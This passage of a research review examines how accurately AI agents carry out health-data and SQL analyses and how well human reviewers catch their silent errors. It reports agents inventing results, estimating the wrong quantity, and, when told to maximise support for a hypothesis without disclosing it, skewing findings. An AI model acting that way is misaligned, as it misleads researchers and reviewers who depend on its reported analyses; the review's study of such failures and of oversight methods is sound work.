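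The 39.9% is out of date, since the models date from 2025. The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 31% of the studies with one set of tools and on 1% with another, where it often stopped after the first answer with a question about whether to continue. The marking is less strict than it sounds because it ignores effect size, so the Moorfields hazard ratio of 1.219 would probably have counted as a match for 1.434. As in the query tests, the reference can also be wrong.

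*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a smaller task, calculating variables that many hospital studies rely on but no database stores directly. One example is a score for organ failure, which an analyst must calculate from laboratory results, drug doses and ventilator settings. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 attempted 28 such variables. Only 13 of 280 runs passed every check, and detailed written guidance reviewed by clinicians raised this to 25. A pass required close agreement in every scored column, over tables with at least 41,000 rows, so many of the failed runs were largely right. But even with the guidance, fewer than one run in ten could have been used in a study without correction.

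The most encouraging result is from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. In *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on target-trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol of a randomised trial they would like to run and then imitate that trial using existing records. For each of 24 protocols, the agent had to produce five linked outputs, including the patient list, the eligibility decisions and the number of people lost at each step. The hardest version used a synthetic database with 1,024 tables.

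| System, hardest database | Program ran | Outputs could be checked | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualTrialHarness | 46 of 48 | 46 | 44 |
| HealthFlow (adapted) | 41 of 48 | 18 | 1 |
| EmulatRx (adapted) | 23 of 48 | 3 | 0 |

Of HealthFlow's 41 successful programs, 23 found no patients, which anybody would notice. Another 17 returned a complete set of outputs with at least one of them wrong, and these would need a reviewer to catch the errors.

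Knowledge of the local database helped most, such as which table records that a nurse gave a drug and which records only that a doctor ordered it. On the three harder types of database, agents that had only a description of the tables never got all five outputs right in 144 attempts. They succeeded in 60.4% of attempts when they could search a collection of local instructions, and in 95.1% when the software picked out the instructions relevant to each step. All of these figures were measured after the agent had received one clarification of the protocol and revised its work. The effect resembles that of the plain-language guide at GSK. It deserves some caution because the same team built the system, the test and the databases. The test also ends once the cohort is built, so the 95.1% does not measure whether hazard ratios are correct.

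### When there is no single right answer

So far, this section has counted a statistic as wrong if it differs from a reference. But competent analysts disagree on many questions. When 29 teams of researchers used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found significant evidence that they do and 9 did not.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated that exercise with AI agents, using the referee data, a trial of AI tools for programmers and an American election survey. They specified the exact quantity to estimate in advance. The datasets aren't about health, but the agents made choices that are familiar from epidemiology, such as which variables to adjust for, what kind of regression to use and how to calculate the uncertainty. An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and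 passed 67% of them. The rest had faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Even among the runs that passed, estimates from the election survey ranged from negative to positive.

The prompt also affected the results. Some agents received neutral instructions, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some were told to find support for it. In the most extreme version, the agent was told to maximise the evidence by any means and not to disclose that it had done so. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with this prompt than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the election survey and 66 in the programming trial. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with the extreme prompt, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

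These figures overstate the risk from ordinary wording. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible, which is closer to what a hopeful colleague might write, had only a modest effect. The greater danger in a company is probably that somebody who dislikes the first answer can keep asking for new analyses, with almost no effort, and report the one they prefer. Each of those analyses might pass review on its own.

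A detailed plan limits this freedom. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 human teams, most of the estimates fell close to that team's result. But in the Moorfields runs, agents with a detailed plan still included a variable that the plan excluded.

### Coding errors and design errors

A reviewer can find coding errors, such as the lost eyes and the injection count, by comparing the code with the plan. A design error is in the plan itself, so the answer can be wrong even when the code matches the plan line by line and every number is reproducible.

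The classic design error is to ignore confounding, which occurs when the groups under comparison already differ in something that affects the outcome. Suppose that doctors tend to give drug X to sicker patients and drug Y to healthier ones, and that the choice of drug makes no difference to anybody's risk of going into hospital:

| Invented numbers | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 250 of 5,000 (5%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
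| Mild disease | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 80 of 8,000 (1%) |
| Everyone | 300 of 10,000 (3.0%) | 180 of 10,000 (1.8%) |

Comparing the two drugs without accounting for severity will show a risk two-thirds higher with drug X. Comparing patients with the same severity removes the difference, but only if the plan includes severity and the database records it. Insurance claims often don't. Reading the SQL or the R script won't show that a variable is missing from the data. Imitating a randomised trial avoids some design errors, such as a badly chosen start date, but not this one. *Target trial emulation*, an article on the method, lists residual confounding, missing data and misclassification among the biases that can remain.

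An agent scored against a reference analysis can even get credit for repeating the reference's design errors. The original analysis in the Moorfields study treated eyes as independent observations, including when both came from the same patient. Several of its variables also violated the central assumption of the Cox model, that a hazard ratio stays the same over time. The agent's original runs repeated both faults. Only one run mentioned the assumption, and none tested it. When Wu and colleagues later asked explicitly for such tests, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs, so it was able to test the assumption but had not done so unprompted.

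M4Bench has the same problem. Its reference code for the organ failure score gives zero points, meaning normal function, to any organ with no measurement. Ill and colleagues therefore describe their benchmark scores as measuring agreement with public code, not clinical correctness. Fan and colleagues' system checks each step of a study against a profile of the data, but they also don't treat passing those checks as sufficient evidence that a result is causally or statistically correct.

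To measure design errors, researchers need a question whose true answer they already know. Chou et al. (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, used a famous American experiment in which job training raised average yearly earnings by $1,794. They withheld the experiment and gave their agent only observational data, in which people who took the training differ from those who did not. An agent that fails to adjust for those differences will get the wrong figure even if its code has no errors. Because a model may have memorized the $1,794 figure, they also made disguised versions of the data with new column names and a different true effect.

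For medicines, the equivalent is a randomised trial of the same drug. *TrialCalibre* (Habibdoust and Song, 2025) proposes that agents first imitate a completed trial using routine data, measure how far their result is from the trial's, and use the gap to correct a second study of a new use for the drug. The system is still a concept. It also needs a completed trial close enough to the new question for the same biases to apply, and companies often turn to health records because they have no such trial.

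## Do the people who check the output catch the errors?

A silent error does no harm if a reviewer notices it before anyone uses the result. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice, and the residual error is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after review. If 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they miss the other 40%, so the residual error is 40% of 10%, or 4%.

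A search of preprints found no experiment that measured what share of errors epidemiologists or statistical programmers catch, though a medical journal may have published one. The nearest substitute is an experiment from October 2026, in which Python users fixed 39% of the silent errors that researchers had planted in an AI agent's code. SQL users with an AI query writer worked faster than people who wrote their own queries, but were no more accurate. Business staff who read a plain-language account of an analysis did not reliably catch any of its flaws, even though the researchers had warned them about mistakes and offered a bonus for finding them.

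### People who read SQL

For *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) recruited 20 working analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and split them at random into two groups. One group used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o drafts a query that the user can read, edit and rerun, and the other wrote queries by hand. Everyone answered the same 12 questions about databases of books, countries and American legislators, with hints that named the columns to use.

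The group with the tool took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, against 64% for the group without it. With only ten people in each group, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 39 percentage points to a gain of 2. Part of the gap came from one user, for whom the tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, the scores were 50% and 64% (p = 0.14). Because the tool's users worked faster, the two groups produced almost the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 by hand.

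| Outcome of 120 answers per group | With the query writer | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, but ran and looked plausible | 34 | 26 |
| Error message | 11 | 12 |
| Empty result | 5 | 2 |
| No answer (mostly timeouts) | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, type unclear | 4 | 2 |

In both groups, most of the wrong answers showed no obvious sign of error. One question was "How many authors are named Adam?", and the correct answer was 21. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that searched for the letters "Adam" anywhere in the name. It also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39, which is as believable as 21 to someone who does not know the database.

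The table also shows that people who wrote their own queries made silent errors in 22% of their answers, compared with 28% for people with the tool. A company that goes back to hand-written queries will still need somebody to check them.

The tool's users did check their queries. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud, who looked up tables or columns on nearly every question. Satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the tool's users were right. They made at least one positive remark on 23 questions and got 10 of those wrong. Confusion was a better guide, since they answered 31% of the questions correctly when they had sounded confused and 67% when they had not. These percentages are rough because only four of the recorded participants had the tool.

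These results don't show how often users caught errors, because the researchers had no record of GPT-4o's first draft of each query. They could not tell whether a user had corrected a wrong draft, accepted one, or made a good one worse. Participants also received a flat $100 regardless of how many answers they got right, so they had little reason to check carefully. A newer model would probably write better drafts, which would raise the score even if users checked no better.

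An older experiment tested only how well people repair faulty queries. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, gave 26 people at an American university a series of faulty queries written by earlier models and asked them to fix as many as they could in 45 minutes. The participants ranged from beginners to experienced SQL users. They fixed 56% of the queries overall, but only 30% of the hard ones.

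They sometimes had help from one of three tools, which explained the query step by step, drew it as a diagram or took corrections through a chat. Success rates with the tools were between 53% and 60%, compared with 55% for people who edited the query without them, and the differences could easily have been due to chance. The chat tool sometimes made matters worse. When one participant asked it to change a column in one part of a query, it also changed another part.

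The share of errors that reviewers catch could be higher or lower than the experiment's 56% repair rate. Every query in the experiment was wrong and the participants were there to fix it, so they never had to decide whether to be suspicious. A reviewer in a company has the harder task of picking out the bad query among mostly correct ones, but can send it back without knowing how to repair it. The experiment also could not measure how often people would reject a correct query, because it did not contain any.

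### A test with planted errors

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers have to mix wrong outputs with correct ones without saying which are which. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew Python, most of whom rated their skill as intermediate. Each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the last two it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements in the task description. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

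Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39%.

| What happened to the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise it | 5 |
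| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

The catch rate rises to 45% if recognising a defect counts as catching it. Participants did more checking than required in nearly all the tasks, but much of the extra checking could not have found the error. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate what a member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but a person has to think of checking refunds to come up with that test.

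More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% for the hardest to 75% for the easiest, so a different set of defects could easily have given an overall rate well above or below 39%.

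Participants were usually confident in their work even when they had failed to fix the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that a query is correct is therefore weak evidence that it is. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so this difference does not prove that slower reviewers find more defects.

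A reviewer has much more to read when an agent carries out a whole analysis than when it writes one short function. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read the usual long list of the agent's steps missed small but consequential errors. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

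### People who do not read code

In many companies, the person who asks for a number cannot read the query that produces it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read plain-language accounts of the methods and results of eight analyses of sales data from a hypothetical television company. A language model had written and run the code for the analyses, and the researchers had checked these accounts against the code.

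The researchers did a lot to make participants suspicious. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words. They earned $8, and the top three received another $6.

Even so, participants found none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones. Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tried only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. In another, it had to explain why sales had suddenly peaked on certain dates. Its answer ignored holidays, and most of the participants, who worked in marketing and sales, did not object. Some criticisms were also wrong. One participant wanted to use more of the data to test the model than to build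 it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

A follow-up survey of 18 people tried clearer layouts. When the account listed the AI's steps one by one, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When it also listed two alternatives for each step, four of nine did. The samples are tiny, and the researchers drew up much of the list of flaws themselves. Some items on the list, such as a variable that might have improved a forecast, are more missed opportunities than errors, but that doesn't easily excuse missing the untested prices.

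People who haven't been warned seem to check very little. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data analysis to use ChatGPT to chart data about films or cars, and to write down what the charts showed. Across 60 sessions, participants tried to verify the data or the calculations three times in total. Eight of the 20 expressed doubts about ChatGPT's reliability, but only two of them tried to verify anything. Average confidence was 3.7 out of 5, although 26 sessions produced a chart that was difficult or impossible to use, a false conclusion in the participant's notes, or both.

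Two of these participants asked about film budgets and takings over time. ChatGPT gave them line charts with almost identical designs but opposite trends, because it had plotted the yearly average for one and the yearly total for the other. Each participant saw only one chart. As with the three answers about drug X, a reader could not tell from the result which question it answered.

Most of the participants were students with nothing at stake, and staff who have to defend a number in a meeting may be more careful. The count of three also comes from what people typed, so it would miss anyone who compared a chart with the data file without mentioning it. Still, the count contrasts with what people say about their own checking. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About three-quarters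 of those who answered a question about checking said that they checked AI output at least some of the time. One method they described was comparing the output with other sources online, which would not help with a patient count that exists only in a company's own database.

These findings weaken the case for self-service tools, which let a colleague in marketing or trial planning query the data directly. Such tools are in demand, since 18 of 26 marketing and sales professionals told Virk and Liu that they used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data every day or every week. Such a colleague may well notice an absurd total but will probably overlook a missing look-back period or a count of stays in place of patients, and a label saying that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to change that. If nobody else sees the answer, it is in effect unsupervised, and the tool has to be accurate enough for the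 purpose without the user's help.

### Why errors pass review

A plausible result gives people no reason to look further. The Python users readily dealt with code that failed the automatic checks, but they left most of the silent defects unfixed. One said they assumed the code was correct when the tests and checks had both passed. Others asked the agent to look for problems in its own work. In a database query, a table of results with no error message is the equivalent of a passed check.

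Omissions are harder to see than mistakes. Virk and Liu observed that participants were more likely to object to a faulty step than to a missing one. When the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, none of the ten participants named one it should have included. This observation comes from reading the answers, not from measuring a difference, but it is plausible because a reader can judge a line of code by looking at it, but has to know what ought to be there to notice that a line is missing. In the drug X query, deleting the condition that excludes earlier users makes the code shorter and easier to read.

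Several of the epidemiological traps in Bayer's tests, including the gout and cervical screening questions, are of this kind. Reviewers may therefore be weakest at catching some of the errors that good models still make.

People also sometimes give up correct judgements when an AI system gives a different answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer.

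The sources seem to have influenced the physicians, who rated whether each one supported the AI's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, and a physician who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have rated its sources generously.

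Generated analyses come with similar support, in the form of tidy comments, a list of codes and a fluent explanation. In the Moorfields study, the output of the run that reversed an effect included a confident explanation of it. The physicians had an answer of their own before they saw the AI's, but a reviewer who starts from the model's number usually has nothing to compare it with and may be easier to persuade.

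Finally, people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers have seen this prevalence effect in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2021 experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when one picture in ten showed one, and a smaller share when such cells were more common.

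Adding reviewers can make errors more likely to be missed if the majority decides. Suppose three reviewers each have a probability p of spotting an error, independently of one another. The probability that at least two spot it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.4, the result is 0.35, so a majority of three does worse than one reviewer alone. A company can avoid this by investigating whenever any reviewer objects, since the probability that at least one spots the error is 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. That figure is optimistic because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. Acting on every objection also produces more false alarms.

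Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 users of a commercial app on which people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. The app also mixed in feedback images, for which it told users the right answer. Some groups saw cancerous cells in 20% of these feedback images, and others in 50%. Individual users in the 20% feedback groups missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the images to be labelled. Those in the 50% feedback groups missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Users were divided at random, so the difference in feedback is the likely cause. Planting extra errors might therefore keep reviewers alert as well as measure how many errors they catch.

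Judging a picture of a cell is very different from reading a page of SQL, so the percentages will not carry over, but the direction of the effect may. Newer models get about one in twenty routine questions wrong, which makes errors rarer than cancerous cells were in any of these experiments. The Python study contains a hint of the same problem. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

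A better model can leave fewer errors after review even if reviewers become less alert. In an invented example, if a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 80 remain. If a better model gets 50 of 1,000 wrong and reviewers catch only 40%, 30 remain. But reviewers then remove only 20 wrong answers, down from 120, for the same amount of reading.

### How far can other groups stand in for epidemiologists?

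*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on real astrophysics and machine learning papers with errors inserted. On the astrophysics papers, the best system detected about 71% of the errors and the two weakest detected at most 2.3%. No comparable figure has been found for the people who sign off analyses of health data.

One study, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), followed a working scientist through three experiments with a team of AI agents. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents made. These percentages seem to cover only errors that the team eventually found, and the agents may have corrected many before the human could see them, so they are not catch rates in the sense used here. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made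 physical and scientific sense. An epidemiologist can make the same kind of check, but it does little to catch silent errors.

There are good reasons to expect professionals to do better than the groups in these experiments. Epidemiologists know many of a study's requirements even if the task description doesn't list them. Skill made a clear difference among the Python users. The SQL users whom Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited were probably not the strongest available. They got 64% of their answers right by hand, whereas database engineers and students had scored 93%, under different conditions, on the collection the questions came from. People may also check more carefully when errors have real consequences. One Python user admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant.

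Other differences suggest that reviewers in a company would do worse than the participants. Each Python task involved a single short function and a written list of every requirement, so a careful reader could have found each defect by comparing the two. A request for "users of drug X" contains no such list, and the query written to answer it may depend on thousands of codes. Two-thirds of the Python tasks contained an error of some kind, and participants learned halfway through how they had done. Their success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, perhaps because of this feedback, although practice could also explain the rise. Reviewers in a company have deadlines, see far fewer errors and may never learn which ones they missed.

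The net effect of these differences is unknown. The most relevant detection rates are from the Python study, at 39% for all participants and 57% for the advanced programmers, and a company that has not tested its own reviewers has little basis for assuming a higher rate. If reviewers caught errors at those rates, a system that got 5% of its answers wrong would still have 2% to 3% wrong after review. A system that got 16% wrong, like the best agents on Bayer's trap questions, would still have 7% to 10% wrong.

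## Which ways of checking find errors that reading the output misses?

A reviewer who only reads the output has nothing to compare a plausible number with. Six kinds of check provide something to compare it with: the analysis plan, a second program, an answer known in advance, individual patient records, a step-by-step account of the query, and another model's evaluation.

No single check finds every error. Comparing the code with a precise plan, or running it on three invented patients, would expose both faulty queries in the drug X example with little effort. A flaw in the plan itself can pass both checks, and finding it usually takes patient profiles or negative controls. Direct measurements of how many errors each check catches in epidemiological queries are lacking, so most of the figures come from related kinds of work.

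### Comparing the code with the plan

For each item in the analysis plan, such as an entry rule or a variable in the statistical model, the reviewer finds the line of code that carries it out. Tracing each line of code back to the plan reveals things that the language model added, such as the injection count in the Moorfields study.

Wu and colleagues drew a seven-part framework from that study. Three parts test a model before anyone relies on it, by running it on a dataset that already has a validated analysis, scoring each stage of the work separately, and varying how detailed the instructions are. Three more cover reviewing its output. The reviewer inspects formulas, entry rules and data structure as well as the headline estimates, compares the code directly with the plan, and asks a clinician whether the direction of each effect makes sense. The last part is to add every error to a checklist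 for the next model.

They list errors and practical remedies, such as stating whether a limit includes the boundary value, avoiding words like "may" in a plan, naming the programming language, and checking the number of rows in the log. They also suggest giving a reason for anything the plan excludes. The finished plan had already done this for the injection count and the remedy failed, so somebody still has to read the formula.

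The framework is untested as an aid to reviewers. Unlike ordinary reviewers, Wu and colleagues had the right answers, so they could look for faults in the scripts whose numbers were wrong.

The method depends on a plan that specifies the details. In *Reproducible variability* (Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues), nine teams of highly qualified researchers tried to rebuild one cohort from a published study's written description. They received the medical codes, so only the logic could vary. On average, a team's interpretation fully matched the original on 4 of the 10 entry rules. The original cohort had 6,196 people, and the teams' cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619. A reviewer could have compared any of these cohorts with the description and found it defensible.

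### Writing the program twice

In double programming, two people work separately from the same plan, compare their results and find out the reason for any difference. In *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2023) surveyed British clinical trials units. Of the 31 that replied, 24 used double programming and 10 used code review. Most of the 24 applied double programming mainly to the trial's primary outcome, presumably because it takes a second programmer's time.

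Firms also use double programming on health records. *Real‐world reproducibility study characterizing patients newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma* (Seesaghur, Petruski‐Ivleva and colleagues, 2020) describes how independent investigators carried out the same plan on British records in two software tools. *Does SDTM Validation Really Require Double Programming?* (Gupta and Sabat Stofsel, 2025) calls the method the "gold standard" for preparing trial data but suggests that technology may have overtaken it. Sabat Stofsel runs a company that sells an alternative to double programming.

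Evidence on how many errors a second, independent analysis catches is indirect. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* reports an attempt to reproduce 150 published studies from the same databases. In half of them, the original effect was between 0.9 and 1.1 times the reproduced one, but the ratio ranged from 0.3 to 2.1. Incomplete reporting and updated data could explain these gaps, so they can't be counted as programming errors. Still, the second analysis revealed differences that readers of the published papers would not have seen.

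The second programmer can also be wrong. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams recomputed the results of one study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams with only a description of the method reproduced the direction and significance of 89.3% of the results, compared with 95.7% for teams that also had the original code. Results matched to two decimal places less often, at 48.1% and 76.9% respectively. Some of the discrepancies came from the checkers' mistakes. A company that adopts double programming will therefore probably spend time on differences that turn out to be harmless.

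The method misses an error only if both programmers make it. If each gets 5% of queries wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one query in 400, and even then their answers may differ, which would reveal the error. But independence is a strong assumption. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

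In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with AI agents. They had agents using various models write 48 programs in three languages, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

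### Why a second run is a weak substitute

A company could replace the second programmer with a second run of the same model at almost no cost, but the second run can repeat the first run's error. At Moorfields, some runs lost the same 184 eyes, so comparing two of those runs would have shown perfect agreement and missed that the cohort was wrong.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured this on 224 programming problems with twelve models. They calculated how much a majority vote among three programs would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured the actual improvement. Groups of programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement expected under independence, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Programs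 were also more likely to fail together on boundary values, which is where the Moorfields code went wrong.

Double programming should do somewhat better than these figures suggest, because any disagreement between the two programs is enough to start an investigation, with no vote needed. Two programs that fail on the same input may also return different wrong answers, though whether they do is uncertain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on general question-answering tests, models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. Nogueira and colleagues found that in code, by contrast, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Using a different model for the second program is sensible in either case, but if a request leaves out the look-back period, both models may well leave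 it out too.

### Checking against known answers

The cheapest known answer is one that the reviewer makes up. Suppose the database contained only these three patients:

| Invented patient | Records of drug X | Hospital stays in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First in March 2024 | 2 |
| 2 | November 2023 and February 2024 | 0 |
| 3 | First in May 2024 | 0 |

Patient 2 is not a new user, so the right answer is one patient in two, or 50%. Without DISTINCT, the query counts two stays for two patients and returns 100%. Without the condition on earlier use, it returns one in three, or 33%. Both mistakes are obvious even to someone who reads no SQL. But somebody has to think of each possible mistake beforehand. A reviewer who never considered earlier use would not have invented patient 2. The test patients also have tidy records, so they can't reveal codes that are missing from the real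 data.

Another known answer is the number of patients left after each entry rule. *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease* describes a reproduction of a published diabetes study. The reproduction found 4,315 people starting one group of drugs, compared with 4,150 in the original, and the same number starting the comparison drugs, 12,517. The counts at each step were also nearly identical. This is good evidence that the two cohorts follow the same rules, but a 4% gap passed as a close match, so the check could miss an error like the one at Moorfields, where the missing eyes were only 3% of the cohort. In the drug X example, 14,000 patients would stand out if an earlier study had 10,000, but counting stays would go unnoticed because it leaves the number of patients unchanged.

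A published prevalence is a cruder comparison because it usually comes from different patients, years and codes. It could reveal a tenfold error but probably not a 30% one.

Negative controls test a comparison between groups. They are pairs of a drug and an outcome with no causal link, so an analysis that finds a link has found bias or chance. Return to the earlier example, in which doctors gave drug X to more of the severely ill and the plan ignored severity. Take an outcome that neither drug affects but that severe disease makes more common, and suppose that it occurs in 2% of severe cases and 1% of mild ones:

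| Invented numbers | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| Mild disease | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 80 of 8,000 (1%) |
| Everyone | 150 of 10,000 (1.5%) | 120 of 10,000 (1.2%) |

An analysis might find a 25% excess, with drug X, of an outcome the drug cannot cause. One such result might be due to chance, so analysts prefer to test many of these outcomes, called negative controls. With 50 of them, about two or three of the 95% confidence intervals should exclude "no difference" by chance. If 15 do, the comparison is biased, even if the code follows the plan exactly.

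Controls take considerable work, because each one needs its own code list and somebody who knows the medicine well enough to rule out a causal link. They can also give false reassurance. In this example, an outcome unrelated to severity would have shown no excess. Controls would also miss the error in a query that counts hospital stays instead of patients, if repeat stays are equally common in both groups. They don't apply when the question concerns a single group, such as what share of drug X's users go into hospital.

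### Reading patient profiles

Analysis code can follow the plan and still select the wrong people, because a diagnosis code in a record does not always mean that the patient has the disease. To check this, a clinician reads the records of a sample of the cohort.

A small sample can expose a common error. In the drug X query without the condition on earlier use, 4,000 of the 14,000 patients had taken the drug before. A reader of 20 random profiles would expect to find about six of these patients, and the chance of finding none is about one in 800. But if only 3% of the cohort did not belong, a sample of 20 would miss the problem more than half the time. Profiles from the cohort also can't reveal eligible people whom the query left out.

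Reading full medical charts is slow, and insurance claims don't include them. *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* (Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2025) describes KEEPER, a system developed by researchers at Johnson & Johnson and elsewhere. For a given disease, KEEPER pulls the relevant entries from a patient's record in an OMOP database, such as symptoms in the month before the diagnosis, earlier illnesses and later treatment, and lists them in a standard order. A person or a language model then judges whether the patient has the disease.

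On ten diseases, the models recognised between 78% and 98% of the true cases (sensitivity) and correctly rejected between 48% and 98% of patients without the disease (specificity), depending on the model and the prompt. These ranges are broadly similar to those of human reviewers. Specificity depended heavily on the prompt. During development, GPT-4 correctly rejected only 3% of patients without the disease when asked for a plain yes or no. An instruction that a single diagnosis is not sufficient evidence raised specificity from 19% to 83%, but the model also missed some more true cases.

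The team then gave GPT-4 the profiles of 25,000 people who might have rheumatoid arthritis. This took 92 hours and cost about $900, whereas human review would have cost $2.5 million at a typical price of $100 per chart. Measured against GPT-4's classifications, a standard definition of the disease found 93% of the cases, but only 56.5% of the people it selected had the disease, a problem that checking the code against the plan would not have revealed.

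The 56.5% is uncertain because GPT-4 accepted only 360 of the 25,000 people. If it wrongly accepted one in 200 of the people it should have rejected, those errors would make up about a third of the 360. The method works best for finding definitions that a clinician should examine more closely. These models are old, and newer ones may judge profiles better.

### Explaining the query step by step

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, built an interface that turns each part of a SQL query into a sentence that a colleague who cannot read SQL can understand, such as "keep the records where the month is January". Users can click a step to see the data at that point, or point at a column's name to see the column. If a step is wrong, the user rewrites the sentence and the software changes the query to match.

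The sentences come from fixed grammatical rules, so they can only describe what the query does, whereas a language model's summary might describe what the query was supposed to do.

Tian and colleagues tested SQLucid on 30 people at an American university, half of whom had never used SQL. Each person used SQLucid and two older tools, and had ten minutes to answer eight questions with each. People got 85% of the questions they completed right with SQLucid, compared with 56% and 67% with the other tools. The first query was right about half the time with all three tools, so most of the gain came from what users did next. People who had never used SQL did almost as well as experts.

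The 85% leaves out questions that people skipped or did not reach. If those count as failures, people answered about 70% of all questions correctly with SQLucid, and about 20% and 43% with the others. This is still much more encouraging than the earlier experiment by Ning and colleagues, in which similar help made no significant difference. One reason for the better result may be that SQLucid runs each step on the whole database, while one of the older tools used a small sample that confused people.

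Several things limit what a company can conclude. The designers tested their own tool, on everyday databases with short questions. Half of the first queries were wrong, so users had good reason to be suspicious, yet 15% of the answers they considered finished were still wrong. A list of steps also does little to reveal a missing step. Someone checking the drug X query would have to notice that no sentence mentions earlier use, though seeing the same patient on several rows might reveal that the query counts stays rather than patients.

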